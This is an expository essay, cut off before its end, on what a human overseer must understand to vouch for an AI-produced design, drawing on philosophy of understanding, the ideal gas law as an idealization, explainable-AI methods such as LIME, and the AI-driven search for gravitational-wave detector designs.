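# What a human overseer must understand to vouch for an AI-produced design

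## What it means to understand a design and to vouch for it

AI systems now produce proofs, computer programs, circuits, molecules and scientific instruments that no person worked out, and people have to decide whether to use them. A *design* here means any worked-out product meant to meet a requirement. The *overseer*, or *reviewer*, is the person who must accept or reject the design and answer for the decision. To *vouch* for a design is to assure others that it meets its requirement and to accept responsibility if it does not. AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that would let people supervise AI work they could not produce or could not check unaided.

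How much a reviewer must understand before vouching for a design is partly an old question. In the 1950s and 1960s, most philosophers of science followed Carl Hempel, who analysed the logic of explanations and left understanding to psychologists. Since about 2000, understanding has become a central topic in the field, and much of that work applies fairly directly to engineering.

Suppose an engineer at a highway agency has to approve an AI-designed steel joint for a truss bridge. A human designer would probably have bolted the diagonal member to a flat plate. The AI system instead proposed a single cast piece with a curved rib across its inner face, a feature the engineer would not have thought of. The drawing comes with four hundred simulated load cases, all within the limits, and a one-paragraph explanation. According to the explanation, the rib carries force around the weld at the foot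 of the diagonal, where repeated traffic loads would otherwise start a crack.

### Believing, knowing and understanding

The engineer may simply believe that the joint works, perhaps because earlier designs from the same system held up. Such a belief can be true by luck, whereas knowledge requires a belief that is true and rests on grounds that make its truth no accident. An engineer who reruns the simulations on independent software and sends a sample casting to a fatigue laboratory knows that the joint works, or comes as near to knowing it as engineers usually do, and can do both checks without any idea of what the rib is for.

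If the explanatory paragraph is correct and comes from a reliable source, the engineer who reads it learns *why* the joint works. Philosophers commonly treat this as ordinary knowledge of a fact, in this case the fact that the joint works because the rib relieves the weld. A person can learn that from one sentence.

Duncan Pritchard's example of a house fire shows the difference between knowing why and understanding why. A fire officer tells a homeowner that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the homeowner repeats this to their young son when he asks why the house burned down. In Pritchard's view, the boy now knows why, since he has a true answer from a trustworthy source, but he does not understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. The engineer who copies "the rib relieves the weld" into the approval memo, with no idea how a rib could do that, is in the same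 position as the boy.

Stephen Grimm, who treats understanding as knowledge of causes, disagrees with this verdict. He has argued that knowing a cause requires some sense of how the effect depends on it, which would mean the boy has less of this knowledge than Pritchard allows. The disagreement matters little for approving bridges, because both philosophers think the boy lacks something that a true sentence about causes did not give him.

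Pritchard also reverses the example. The owner of the house is surrounded by people in fire officers' uniforms, nearly all of them on their way to a costume party, and happens to ask the one real officer. The owner gets the true answer and sees how wiring could do the damage. Pritchard counts this as understanding but not as knowledge, because the owner could so easily have asked an impostor. An engineer would be in the same position after happening to open the one sound explanation in a project folder that also held a dozen fabricated ones.

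Alison Hills agrees that understanding why requires a true explanation but not knowledge. De Losada, in *Understanding Requires Knowledge*, a talk to Oxford's Ockham Society, argues that this view commits Hills to attributing understanding in some cases where doing so is very unattractive. De Losada also argues that the requirements on acting for a reason give grounds to expect understanding to require knowledge. The point about action matters here whoever is right about understanding, because people sign approvals for reasons. The engineer with the lucky folder should not sign, even if that engineer does in some sense understand the joint.

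So far we have discussed understanding a single fact. The entry *Understanding in Epistemology* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes *understanding-why* as what people ascribe in sentences such as "I understand why the house burnt down". *Objectual understanding* is the grasp of a whole subject or system, such as steel bridges or metal fatigue, and of how its parts depend on one another. A person can have one kind of understanding without the other. A veteran of steel bridges may have no idea why this odd joint works. A new graduate, after a good briefing, may understand exactly why it works but miss that the rib hides the weld from the inspectors who will come every two years with a torch. The veteran would probably notice the hidden weld, but no answer in the file covers it because nobody asked about inspection.

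Both kinds come in degrees. The parent understands the fire better than the boy does, and an electrician understands it better than the parent. How much is enough depends on the job. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025) makes this point with the example of a taxi driver, who may understand a car well enough to drive it but not well enough to deal with a breakdown.

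### Three accounts of grasp

Philosophers call what the boy lacks *grasp*. A person who grasps an explanation can apply it to new cases, not just believe or repeat it. Philosophers disagree about what grasp consists of.

In *Understanding Why* (2016), Hills answers with a list of abilities. When one thing is the reason for another, a person who understands has control of the relation between them and can reason from either one to the other. The bridge joint illustrates each ability.

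| Ability on Hills's list | What it would mean for the joint |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Read the paragraph and see how each step leads to the next |
| Explain in one's own words | Sketch the path of the force for a colleague without borrowing the paragraph's phrases |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Hear that a rib diverts force from the weld, and infer that the weld should last |
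| Draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case | Hear that another joint has a rib half as deep, and infer what happens to its weld |
| Supply the reason, given the fact | Hear that the weld has lasted, and name the rib as the cause |
| Supply the right reason in a similar but different case | Hear that a sister joint cracked after six years, and say what probably went wrong |

The abilities that deal with similar cases are the main test of understanding. A practiced memo writer can paraphrase a paragraph without following it, but the paragraph does not contain the answer for the half-depth rib. Hills does not specify how many similar cases a person must get right, or how much they may differ from the original. This suits a notion that comes in degrees, but an agency with a bridge to approve would have to set its own threshold.

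Henk de Regt looks at the theory behind the explanation. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), he and Dennis Dieks proposed a criterion for when a theory is intelligible and stressed that the theories that meet it can change with time and circumstance. In de Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, as quoted in Kareem Khalifa's review of the same title in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a theory is intelligible for scientists in a given context if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". De Regt counts a phenomenon as understood when someone can explain it with an intelligible theory and the explanation is internally consistent and fits the observations.

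For the joint, the theory is that of fatigue in welded steel. Engineers commonly assume that the number of load cycles *N* a weld survives falls with the cube of the stress range *S*, the swing in stress each time a truck passes:

*N* ∝ 1/*S*³

An engineer comfortable with this relation can immediately predict that slightly heavier trucks will shorten the weld's life considerably, and that a rib which halves the stress range will add many years, without first calculating that the life increases by a factor of eight. Another engineer may enter the same relation into software every week without knowing what result to expect. For de Regt, the theory is intelligible only to the first engineer, because intelligibility depends on the user's skills as well as on the theory. His criterion is a sufficient condition, so there may be other ways to make a theory intelligible.

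De Jong and De Haro extend the criterion from theories to devices. They call a device intelligible to people who can recognise the characteristic consequences of its operation without operating it. They describe a device by its physical structure, the phenomenon it produces, its direct aim and its ultimate aim. For the joint, these would be the ribbed casting, the flow of force through the steel, holding two members together, and a bridge that carries traffic. They also distinguish operators, who are given both the aim and the device, from designers, who are given the aim and must find the device, and innovators, who start with neither.

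A reviewer does not fit this scheme well. The engineer is given both the joint and its purpose, which makes the engineer an operator under the classification, and operators often need to know only what a device does. But an engineer who knew only that the joint holds two members together could not judge whether it will keep holding them. Approval seems to require a designer's level of insight into structure and phenomenon, without the designer's freedom to change either. The scheme also applies directly only to physical devices; de Jong and De Haro say that software would need further theoretical work.

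Khalifa's review raises an objection to de Regt that bears on AI explanations in particular. Just-so stories, plausible tales that someone has made up to fit the facts, seem able to pass the test. An engineer could reason fluently with the story about the rib, and it could agree with all four hundred load cases, while the weld in fact survives because the casting happens to be thicker there. De Regt does require that explanations fit the observations, but treats the fit as a value that scientists may weigh differently from case to case, and Khalifa thinks this makes the worry worse. (Whether a false account can ever give understanding is a separate dispute, which the ideal gas law brings out better than a bridge does.)

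Khalifa's own account, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), argues that philosophers should revise but not abandon the older view that to understand is just to know an explanation. On this account, a person with a roughly correct belief about what explains a fact already has a minimal understanding of it. Understanding improves as the person grasps more of the correct explanations and the relations between them, and as that grasp comes closer to scientific knowledge. Scientists get such knowledge by comparing the plausible rival explanations against the evidence until they hold a belief that could not easily have been wrong.

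By this standard, the engineer's next step is to list rival explanations. The rib may divert force. The extra metal may lower the stress everywhere, whatever its shape. Or the simulation may divide the steel into pieces too coarse to show the peak stress at the weld, and the joint may not be good. Running one more simulation, with the rib removed and the same weight of steel spread evenly over the casting, would help distinguish the first two explanations. Dividing the steel more finely around the weld would test the third.

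The accounts can rank the same people differently. An engineer who has an excellent feel for steel and answers every question about altered ribs, but never considered a rival explanation, does well on Hills's and de Regt's accounts and less well on Khalifa's. A slow, thorough colleague who has ruled out the rival explanations but needs software to answer any new question does better on Khalifa's account than on the other two. When the same system produces both the design and the explanation, Khalifa's demand seems the most useful of the three for vouching, because the most likely failure is then a fluent but false explanation. It helps less with a reviewer who has the right explanation and good evidence for it but cannot use it.

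### What-if questions

In practice, an examiner would ask the engineer much the same questions under any of these accounts. The philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to the ability to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" Chen, Grimm and colleagues use this idea in their 2026 review article, *Machine understanding*, to explain the metaphors of "seeing" and "grasping". Someone who understands a system can anticipate how a change in one part will, or will not, change the others.

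Their illustration compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations. The other computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is distance, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on a particular test it gets 76% of the answers right, while the table gets 83%. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will prefer the table, but someone who thinks the score is only indirect evidence of understanding can prefer the formula, because only the formula expresses how distance depends on time.

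The engineer's file of load cases is a table of this sort. It may well predict the joint's behaviour under the listed loads better than any rule of thumb the engineer knows. But it has no entry for a truck convoy that nobody simulated, or for a casting that comes out of the foundry two millimetres too thin.

De Jong and De Haro propose that the way to assess understanding of technology is to ask what-if questions about changes in a device's structure, performance and appropriateness. For the joint, a question about structure would be what happens to the weld if the rib is thinner. A question about performance would be what it means if the joint begins to flex more than the drawings predict. A question about appropriateness would be whether this is still the right sort of joint if the agency decides to run trams over the bridge.

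The test has two difficulties. Somebody has to know the right answers in order to mark it, and with a novel design perhaps nobody does until they build a thinner rib and load it. The engineer can also answer nearly any what-if question by running the simulation again. Chen and colleagues distinguish a system alone from a system with tools, and give the example of graduates who understand logic when they have pencil and paper. Similarly, an engineer may pass with the software but fail without it, which is acceptable because engineers work with software. But the engineer still has to think of which questions to simulate. De Regt's phrase about exact calculation is useful here because an engineer with a rough expectation of the answer can tell which question is worth running and notice when the result looks wrong.

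### Whether one person can pass understanding to another

The engineer's problem would be much smaller if people could understand something just by being told it, the way they can learn a train time. The AI system, or a colleague who had studied the joint, would state the explanation, and the engineer would then understand the joint.

The boy in Pritchard's example is the standard evidence against the view that understanding can be passed on by telling. He received a true explanation from someone he was right to trust, but still did not understand. Hills's list of abilities suggests a reason. Telling people that the rib relieves the weld gives them a belief, but not the ability to work out what a half-depth rib would do, just as describing a tennis serve doesn't teach them to serve. Linda Zagzebski holds that people can give others understanding only indirectly, as when a good teacher sets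 up conditions in which the student may reach it.

Defenders of testimony reply that the parent told the boy very little. The boy doesn't know how bad wiring leads to a fire, but the parent could tell him that a damaged wire gets hot, the covering around it chars, and the dry wood behind it catches fire. That explanation would also be testimony. A child who took it in could answer some what-if questions, such as whether the house would have burned with the power off. Defenders conclude that people do acquire at least some explanatory stories by being told them, and that Pritchard's boy lacks one because he was told too little.

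The defenders seem right that one person can give another the materials for understanding, but how much the listener understands depends on what they already know. "The rib carries force around the weld" is about as short as "faulty wiring caused the fire", and an engineer with twenty years of experience with steel bridges may see at once from it how the joint works, where it might fail and what to test. A reviewer who has never thought about fatigue would learn almost nothing from the same sentence. A briefing can therefore quickly give understanding-why to a reviewer who already has objectual understanding of the field, but a longer explanation is a poor substitute for that background. This assumes that somebody has a true explanation to give, and there may be no such person when the design comes from an opaque process, whose steps nobody can follow.

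### Vouching without understanding, and understanding without vouching

The philosopher Catherine Elgin holds that understanding a topic requires endorsing the body of information that makes up one's understanding of it. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, grants that this gives the right result in some cases. For example, someone puzzled by a friend's fear of water may invent a detailed, coherent story about the friend's childhood, but does not understand the fear without evidence for the story. Gordon still thinks the requirement is too strong, and adapts an example from Jennifer Lackey to show why. Stella, a devout creationist, teaches graduate seminars on evolution, and colleagues admire her deep appreciation of how the theory holds together. She believes the theory is false, but it is hard to insist that she does not understand it.

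An engineer who distrusts cast joints on principle may be in something like Stella's position, able to explain this joint perfectly and answer every what-if question about it, but unwilling to sign. Signing without understanding is even easier, since a signature takes only a few seconds. Vouching involves a commitment to other people as well as a state of mind. Here those people are the agency, the contractor and the drivers, who will rely on the engineer's assurance because they cannot check the joint themselves.

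Those people mainly need the assurance to be correct. The engineer who reran the simulations and broke a sample in the laboratory may have done enough for that, at least for the loads in the file and the joint exactly as drawn. But bridges rarely stay as drawn. Suppose that three years later a contractor asks to drill a small drain hole through the rib because water is collecting behind it. An engineer who understands why the joint works will want to know where the hole would go, since it might interrupt the path that keeps force away from the weld. An engineer who knows only that the joint passed four hundred load cases has no particular reason to object, because the hole is small and far from the weld, and none of those cases includes it.

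## Whether understanding must be true: the ideal gas law

The one-paragraph explanation of the bridge joint is probably not exactly true. Short explanations of complicated things rarely are, and scientists rely on many that they know are partly false. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood that makes a model simpler to use an *idealization*. They disagree about whether a person can understand something through an idealization, and have argued mostly about one example from school physics, the ideal gas law. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, call the interpretation of this law arguably the front line of the debate.

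The law is

*PV* = *nRT*

where *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas in moles, *T* the absolute temperature and *R* a constant. Physicists can derive it by treating the molecules as points that neither attract nor repel one another. Each molecule then has the whole volume to itself, whatever the others are doing, so the number of possible arrangements of *N* molecules grows as *V* to the power *N*. Pressure depends on how fast the logarithm of that number grows with volume, which works out as *N*/*V*. Multiplying by the temperature and a constant gives the law.

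Real molecules take up room and attract one another, so one molecule's position affects where the others are likely to be. This makes the first step of the derivation wrong. Yet people who learn the law seem to understand something new about gases, such as why a sealed can may burst in a fire.

### Carbon dioxide in a tank

How wrong the law is depends on how tightly the gas is packed. The van der Waals equation is a less idealized alternative, with one correction for the room that molecules take up and another for their attraction:

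*P* = *RT*/(*v* − *b*) − *a*/*v*²

Here *v* is the volume per mole. For carbon dioxide, the standard value of *a*, which accounts for the attraction between molecules, is about 3.59 L²·atm/mol², and that of *b*, which accounts for the space they take up, is about 0.0427 L/mol. The table compares the two equations at 300 K (about 27 °C).

| Gas and volume per mole | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Error of the ideal law |
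|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, 24.6 litres | 1.001 atm | 0.997 atm | 0.4% too high |
| Carbon dioxide, 0.5 litres | 49 atm | 39 atm | about 25% too high |
| Hydrogen, 0.5 litres | 49 atm | 51 atm | about 4% too low |

At ordinary atmospheric pressure, hardly anyone would notice the difference between a gas's actual pressure and its ideal pressure. In the compressed gas, attraction between the molecules lowers the pressure by about 14.4 atmospheres and the space they take up raises it by about 4.6, so the actual pressure is nearly ten atmospheres below the ideal.

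Suppose an engineer has to size the wall of a 50-litre tank that will hold 100 moles of carbon dioxide. The ideal gas law gives a pressure of 49 atmospheres, so the engineer designs for that plus the usual margin. The gas will exert only 39 atmospheres, so the wall is thicker than it needs to be and the tank is safe.

Now suppose the tank is already in a basement, and the engineer wants to use its pressure, 39 atmospheres, to calculate how much gas would escape in a leak. Solving the ideal law for *n* gives about 80 moles, but the tank holds 100. Ventilation designed for 80 moles would have to handle a quarter more gas than planned, and carbon dioxide can suffocate people. The engineer used the same law for the same gas at the same density in both cases, but the error was harmless in the first and is dangerous here.

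The ideal law underestimates the pressure of hydrogen at this temperature, so the engineer can't conclude that it always overestimates pressure. Hydrogen molecules attract one another so weakly that the room they take up has a larger effect. The error is small enough for an ordinary safety margin to cover, but it makes the design look safer than it is.

### What may be false

Elgin defends a *non-factive* account, on which content known to be false can itself constitute understanding. She has argued since *True Enough* (Elgin 2004) that a useful falsehood need only be true enough for its purpose. She accepts that an inaccuracy which helps with one purpose may mislead with another, as in the two tank problems.

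Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, also makes the stronger claim that people often *ought* to leave the complications out. Physicists have an equation, the virial equation, that they can make as accurate as they like by adding terms:

*Pv*/*RT* = 1 + *B*/*v* + *C*/*v*² + …

They still keep the ideal law. Elgin thinks presenting the long equation implies that its extra terms matter. Where they don't, the reader gets a worse idea of what the gas's behaviour depends on. Her biological example is the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations for how predator and prey numbers rise and fall together. It applies to cheetahs and gazelles and to starfish and mollusks, although it contains nothing about how any of these animals breed. A detailed account of each species would explain that species better but would hide the pattern they share. Elgin therefore does not regard idealizations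 as a concession to weak minds, and in her conference abstract *Models in Scientific Understanding* she maintains that even an omniscient God would do well to use them.

Jonathan Kvanvig's account of understanding is *quasi-factive*. According to Carter and Gordon (2016), in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, it requires all of a person's central beliefs about a subject to be true but allows peripheral ones to be false. This suits the expert who has one minor fact wrong. The gas law is a harder case because the assumption that molecules do not interact is central to its derivation. Taylor (2023), in *Afactivism about understanding cognition*, explains that quasi-factivists usually answer that the physicist accepts a different, true proposition, such as that the law is close enough to the truth here. John Greco compares this to saying it is three o'clock when it is 3:01.

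A *factive* account requires what a person grasps to be true. Michael Strevens reconciles this with idealization through a rule for reading models. Under this rule, physicists who set the attraction between molecules to zero are saying that it makes no difference to what they want to explain, which is correct at low density. They are not denying that the attraction exists. Strevens gives the example of a baseball that smashes a window while the players shout. The shouts shake the glass slightly but make no difference to whether it breaks.

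This reading gives sensible verdicts on the tank. A wall built for 49 atmospheres will hold whether or not the molecules attract one another, so attraction makes no difference to the fact that it holds. It does make a difference to how many moles go with a pressure of 39 atmospheres, and anyone who uses the ideal law for that has marked it as irrelevant when it isn't. (Taylor counts Strevens as a factivist in one place and as a quasi-factivist in another, which suggests how thin the line between the two can be.)

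Strevens's argument depends on scientists knowing how to interpret their models, but beginners often do not know how. Elgin's example is an eight-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes. Strictly, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. The child takes the falsehood literally but still seems to understand evolution better than before.

Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, replies that the improvement comes entirely from true beliefs the child picks up along with the false one, such as that humans have non-human ancestors and changed gradually. Ross argues that if two children share the false belief but one thinks the change happened overnight, the other understands evolution better, so understanding seems to vary with the true beliefs. Ross also argues that if a child already has all the relevant true beliefs, adding the belief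 about apes would not improve the child's understanding.

Ross extends the argument to scientific models. Crows on Mandarte Island in British Columbia open whelks by dropping them onto rocks from about five metres. A biologist's model shows that this height is a good compromise between the energy the crow spends and the chance that the shell breaks. The model simplifies by treating all crow flight as horizontal. A reader who never notices the simplification will still learn why five metres is a good height. Ross holds that no falsehood is part of understanding, although a person may need to believe one to reach that understanding.

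### Convenience or understanding

In *Idealizations and Understanding*, Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) ask what the false part of an idealization contributes. They grant that ignoring the forces between molecules makes the calculation easier and highlights that those forces hardly matter in a thin gas. They then include the forces again by using the virial equation, in which *B* accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, *C* for interactions among three, and so on. When the volume per mole is large, all these terms become very small, leaving the ideal gas law.

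With the constants above, *B* for carbon dioxide is about −0.10 litres per mole, so the first correction, *B*/*v*, is about −0.004 in the thin gas and −0.2 in the compressed gas. Someone with the longer equation can see that the forces are negligible in the first case and important in the second, which the ideal law alone does not show. They can also learn everything about the thin gas that they could have learned from the ideal law. What people learn from the ideal law about the thin gas is true only because it agrees with the longer equation. If the extra terms had stayed large, leaving them out would have led people to believe something false. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that the false part of the idealization adds convenience and that any contribution to understanding comes from the parts that are approximately true.

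An obvious reply is that without the convenience, nobody would have noticed that the forces were irrelevant. They answer with a deliberately silly case, in which people realise that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only because they believe that gas particles are sentient beings who have banished Einstein. The belief leads them to a truth, but it would be odd to credit it with any value as an insight into gases. (Khalifa had earlier taken the other side in *Non-Factive Understanding*, which he co-wrote, and has since rejected its assumption that easier calculation and salience have this kind of value.) They aim only to shift the burden of proof, and they leave open that someone might find a better example than the gas law.

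Sullivan and Khalifa seem right about where the evidence for a simplification comes from, but convenience matters more to a reviewer than the word suggests. They distinguish understanding a phenomenon from the *legibility* of a model, meaning how easily people can grasp it, and point out that plenty of crackpot models are legible. But they allow that scientists may need to find a model legible before it can give them understanding. An engineer who cannot make sense of a full simulation of the steel gets no understanding from it, however accurate it is. A legible simplification may be the only account the engineer can use, and the fuller one is then needed mainly to check it.

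### Coherent fictions

Carter and Gordon argue against non-factive views, which hold that understanding can consist of falsehoods. On such views, a wholly false theory whose parts support one another might seem to count as understanding. They give the example of someone who has learned quantum mechanics from sham books full of false information. People who found out about the books would stop saying that this person understood quantum mechanics, which would be hard to explain if truth had nothing to do with understanding.

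Elgin still requires the whole network of commitments to be grounded in fact, to respond to evidence and to support useful inferences. The gas law meets these conditions, since anyone who compresses carbon dioxide can see where it stops working. A typical delusion does not, because the deluded person explains away contrary evidence. But Elgin leaves it somewhat unclear how much falsehood is too much. In *True Enough*, a review of her 2017 book of the same name, de Regt (2018) calls her position on truth "somewhat vague and ambiguous". In *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, Kelp (2017) asks what being grounded in fact could amount to and doubts that the most obvious answers work.

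Kvanvig's account rules out the wholly false theory because that theory's central claims are not true, but it has trouble with a theory that is true by luck. Kelp imagines the founder of a sect who invents a theory of some biological phenomenon, along with supporting data, because the theory suits the sect. By coincidence, the founder ends up with exactly the beliefs that a careful biologist reached through research. The two sets of beliefs are equally true, coherent and informative, so on Kelp's reading Kvanvig must say that the founder and the biologist understand the phenomenon equally well. Kelp thinks the biologist clearly understands it better. This case is worrying for anyone who reviews AI-written explanations, because a fluent account that nobody derived from evidence may sometimes happen to be right.

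Strevens also excludes the false theory, because he requires a correct explanation. Ross allows for degrees of understanding. Ptolemy's astronomers were wrong that the sun goes round the Earth, but they did come to believe that many heavenly bodies move regularly and without divine intervention, and Ross gives them credit for that. An engineer who believed a false explanation of the bridge joint would earn similar partial credit. The explanation might include a good deal of truth about steel and fatigue, and the engineer would understand those things but not why this joint works.

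None of these accounts lets the engineer tell whether an explanation is true just by thinking about it. A coherent but false explanation can feel the same as a correct one to the person who holds it. The engineer still has to compare rival explanations and run tests that could prove the favoured one wrong.

### A reviewer with a simplified account

Suppose the AI system writes, in its paragraph about the joint, that the rib carries the force around the weld and the weld carries none. A fuller simulation shows that the weld still carries a tenth of the force it would carry without the rib. Fatigue life is inversely proportional to the cube of the stress range, so a tenth of the stress gives a thousand times the life. An overseer can therefore treat the force as zero when deciding whether traffic will crack this weld.

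A contractor then offers to save money by making the weld a tenth as thick, since it supposedly carries no force. The weld still carries a tenth of the force it carried before anyone added the rib, so thinning it that much would return the stress to its original level. Assuming that the weld carries no force was harmless for approving the joint as drawn, but would now help to crack it.

On Elgin's view, the engineer may accept "the weld carries nothing" as part of a real understanding of the joint, as long as the purpose is the original one. On Kvanvig's, the engineer must be right that the rib diverts most of the force but may be wrong about the rest while it is peripheral. The contractor's proposal makes it central. Carter and Gordon admit that philosophers have not worked out what makes a belief central. On one version of the view, which they attribute to Wilkenfeld, practical circumstances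 determine which beliefs are central, so it is rather close to Elgin's.

Strevens would let the engineer use the false sentence, but only to mean that the weld's share of the force makes no difference to whether this weld cracks. Ross thinks the engineer could believe the sentence literally, without knowing that it is a simplification, and still understand the joint through the true beliefs that come with it. Ross reports that Greco, by contrast, thinks a scientist who does not realise that the gas law is idealized understands the law itself but not gases.

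Whoever is right about that, an engineer who does not know that "none" is a simplification has no reason to refuse the thinner weld. Ross can accept this, since such an engineer lacks an important true belief and so understands less. The other accounts support the same conclusion. Elgin holds that using a model correctly requires knowing what it assumes and which inferences it does not support. Strevens's account requires readers who can tell what the zero stands for, and Sullivan and Khalifa check the short account against a fuller one.

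A reviewer should know what the simplified account leaves out, for which questions the omission is harmless, and whether the resulting error makes the design look safer or more dangerous than it is. For the joint, the account leaves out a tenth of the force. This is harmless for the weld as drawn, but it makes any thinner weld look safer than it would be. An engineer who knew this could turn the contractor down even if they couldn't follow the full simulation.

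This assumes that somebody can tell which parts of the account are simplifications. Physicists agree on this for the gas law, but Taylor argues that cognitive scientists do not agree on it for explanations of the mind, and that without such agreement none of the three positions can settle what people can understand from a given explanation. A reviewer can face the same problem with an AI system's explanation. The sentence "the weld carries none" reads the same whether it rounds down a tenth or a half, or is a mistake. The engineer has to get the actual figure, preferably from software that did not write the explanation.

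### Simplified explanations of AI models

Sometimes a reviewer wants an explanation of the AI model itself. For instance, a bank may want to know why a neural network refused a loan. Such a network can have billions of adjustable connections, and even the people who trained it often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer.

One common method, LIME, builds a second, much simpler model to explain a single decision. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, changing the salary in one and the debt in another, and runs them all through the network. It then fits a linear equation to the network's outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The sizes of the terms in the equation indicate which features mattered most. In one well-known demonstration, LIME showed that a program that was good at telling photographs of wolves from those of huskies was relying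 on snow in the background.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to relying on such methods when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that explaining an opaque model after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm, and that developers should instead build models people can interpret. Rudin even writes that such explanations "must be wrong". The network does not compute a linear equation, so the equation will sometimes give a different answer from the network. If it never did, the bank could use the equation and discard the network. Boris Babic and colleagues say these explanations give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the network better.

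Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both facts about LIME but denies that they rule out understanding. The ideal gas law also misrepresents how its subject works and gives somewhat wrong answers. Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods help in the same ways as those of scientific models. They make the explanation simple enough to follow, mark features as unimportant by setting their influence to zero, and focus the explanation on changes an applicant could plausibly make. But a feature marked as unimportant may still matter if it changes a lot. An applicant who is told that debt played no part in the refusal has learned something about small changes in debt, but could be badly misled about the effect of doubling it. Similarly, the ideal gas law is accurate at 24.6 litres per mole but can be far off at half a litre.

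The comparison answers the claim that an unfaithful explanation can never give understanding, but it does not show that any particular explanation succeeds. Fleisher admits that many current uses may not be well supported. LIME and a rival method, SHAP, can rank different features as most important in the same decision, and adversaries can manipulate some methods. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) also starts from the point that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to separate idealizations from explanations that deceive.

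Physicists can trust the gas law at low density because they have measured real gases and have better equations to compare it with. People who use LIME have an advantage over physicists because they can query the network as often as they like and count how often the simple equation agrees with it. But two explanations might agree with the network about equally often and still list different features, so the applicant wouldn't know what to change. Even a perfect account of how the network reaches its answers would not show that those answers depend on anything relevant to whether people repay loans.

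Rudin's advice avoids the problem wherever it can be followed. According to Fleisher, Rudin argues that for many uses an interpretable model is about as accurate as an opaque one. Fleisher agrees that in those cases there is strong reason to prefer the interpretable model. They differ mainly over tasks such as image recognition, where many developers think giving up neural networks would greatly reduce accuracy. The highway engineer may have a similar choice. If a bolted plate would last nearly as long as the cast joint, the engineer has good reason to use the plate, because engineers know from long experience where their simplified account of bolted plates goes wrong.

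## Gravitational-wave detectors that physicists learned to explain

A highway engineer who distrusts an odd casting can usually use a bolted plate instead, but physicists who want to detect fainter gravitational waves have less to fall back on. Thousands of people have thought hard about the standard detector for forty years, as the physicist Aephraim Steinberg points out in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. One group therefore used a program to search for different detectors, and then had to work out what it had found.

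Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as collisions of black holes. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected one in 2015, looks for them with an interferometer. A laser shines on a beamsplitter, a partly reflecting mirror that sends half the light down each of two four-kilometre arms set at a right angle. Mirrors return the light to the beamsplitter, where the two beams meet again. Operators adjust the arms so that the crests of one beam fall on the troughs of the other and almost no light leaves by the output. A passing wave stretches one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. The beams then no longer cancel as fully, and a little light reaches the detector.

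Most later improvements came from adding mirrors. An extra mirror in each arm forms a cavity where light bounces about 300 times, so a four-kilometre arm works like a 1,200-kilometre one. The remaining difficulty is largely quantum noise. Photons arrive irregularly, which blurs the reading, and they also push on the mirrors. A stronger laser reduces the blurring but disturbs the mirrors more.

### How Urania searched

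*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program called Urania that searches for new arrangements of lasers and mirrors. Just ten optical parts allow more than 100 million layouts, too many to try one by one. Urania instead uses a grid in which each cell holds a beamsplitter, or a device that routes light differently depending on its direction, with mirrors on all four sides. Light enters from three edges of the grid, and a detector sits on the fourth. The largest grid, five cells by five, has up to 463 adjustable numbers, including the transparency and mass of the mirrors, the distances between them and the power of the lasers.

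A perfectly transparent mirror has the same effect as no mirror, so the program can change the layout by adjusting numbers smoothly instead of choosing between separate blueprints. LIGO's own layout is one setting of the grid.

Urania minimizes a score that is roughly

loss = average of log *S*(*f*) + penalties

where *S*(*f*) is the smallest ripple the detector could pick up at frequency *f*, and the penalties apply when a design puts more light on a part than it could stand. The program starts from a pool of thousands of settings, mostly random, and runs a thousand optimizations in parallel. Each one picks a setting from the pool, with a preference for good ones, disturbs it slightly and improves it until it stops getting better. Meanwhile other routines pick designs from the pool, remove parts that have no effect on sensitivity, and put the simpler versions back. The whole search took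 about 1.5 million processor-hours, or some 170 years for a single processor.

The researchers scored each design at 100 frequencies. When they used fewer, the search produced designs with extremely narrow resonances at the frequencies they were checking, which would score well but be nearly useless as detectors.

The researchers compared the designs with Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's present detectors, after re-optimizing more than fifty of its parameters for each range of frequencies. A design that beats this baseline should owe its advantage to a new layout and not just to better tuning, provided the optimizer came close to Voyager's best settings.

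The version that *Physical Review X* published in 2025 reports 50 designs that outperform the baseline. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* (Kuthunur, 2025) reports that one of them is 1.6 times as sensitive to supernovae. A detector that can detect events 1.6 times as far away covers about four times the volume of space, so it might record four times as many events. The largest gain is for the signals that neutron stars give off just after they merge. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page from Adhikari's side of the collaboration, reports about 50 times the observable volume for these signals, compared with two to five times for the all-purpose designs.

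### From a working design to an explanation

The researchers describe an unsimplified grid as far too complex to be a practical detector. It was also too complex to understand, so they simplified it first. A routine set each mirror to fully transparent or fully reflecting and kept the change if sensitivity hardly changed. This removed most of the lasers. Where a stretch of the grid carried almost no signal, they replaced it with a laser of the same strength and phase. Where two mirrors only delayed the light, they replaced them with a single mirror. They then optimized the remaining design again.

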